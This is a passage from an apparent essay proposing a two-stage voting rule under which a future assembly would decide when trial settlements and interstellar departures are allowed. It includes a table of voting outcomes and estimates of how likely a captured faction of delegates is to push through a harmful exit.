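These cases suggest an exit rule for the assembly that combines lasting agreement with stages.

1. Every ten years the assembly votes on whether to move to the next stage. Nobody can cancel the vote.
2. A move needs 67 of all 100 seats in two consecutive ballots, or 60 of them in five consecutive ballots.
3. The first stage allows trial settlements inside the solar system, under the laws that people propose for colonies elsewhere. Nobody may build a ship that could leave, and any 51 delegates can close a trial.
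4. The second stage lifts the ban. Ballots count towards it only after the first stage has begun.
5. Nothing that anybody builds or claims in the meantime gives them a right to another star.
6. Any amendment that would let settlers leave, or would abolish the assembly, has to pass through the same two stages.

The first two rows of the table show a majority too small to meet the test quickly. The other rows show how soon a larger or briefer majority could leave the interim period.

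| Delegates who vote to move on | First stage begins | Ships may leave |
|---|---|---|
| 55 in every ballot | Never | Never |
| 60 to 66 in every ballot | After 40 years | After 90 years |
| 67 or more in every ballot | After 10 years | After 30 years |
| 90 in a single year of panic | Never | Never |

So the 55 shipowners fail, however long they wait. A majority of 70 succeeds, but it has to wait thirty years and defend its case in four public ballots. No rule short of a veto for small groups could stop it. Deleting the stages first would not save time, because that would take two ballots and lifting the ban would take two more.

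Under a 67-vote rule, a stalling minority of 34 to 40 delegates could have blocked any departure forever. Here it can delay the first departure by no more than sixty years, provided that everybody else stays united. That condition is demanding because, if 34 delegates always vote no, at most six of the other 66 can defect in any ballot.

The second route also helps a faction that wants to leave. With 30 captured delegates, and the others voting as in the earlier model, a harmful proposal gets 60 votes about 35% of the time. Its chance of winning any given five ballots in a row is only about 1 in 200, but its chance of doing so at least once over five centuries of ballots is about 15%. The main benefit of having two stages is that each needs its own run of votes, which reduces the chance that the ships actually leave in that time to only about 1%.

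The rule does not deal with 41 delegates who always vote no. The founders could let 55 votes in ten consecutive ballots suffice, but then the shipowners could succeed just by waiting. It would be better to relax the rule only after a very long time, for example by letting 51 votes in five consecutive ballots be enough for each stage after 10,000 years. A captured assembly would probably end the interim period soon after that date, which is a real drawback. But a reflection that never ends would also lose nearly everything humanity might have done, so at some point the risk of a bad exit becomes smaller than the risk of never leaving.

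The rules provide no quick way to end the interim period if a disaster makes the solar system unlivable. The founders could add one, but a faction would soon claim such a disaster in order to use it, and settlements elsewhere in the solar system would protect people against most dangers that threaten only Earth.

Voting rules can't help if most delegates have come to prefer the static world, as Hanson expects. The automatic ballot is a modest safeguard, since it makes them say so every ten years. The trial settlements might do more, and the founders could allow a few from the start. People who grew up under different laws on Mars or in the asteroid belt would at least know from experience that another way of living is possible, and some of them would hold seats.
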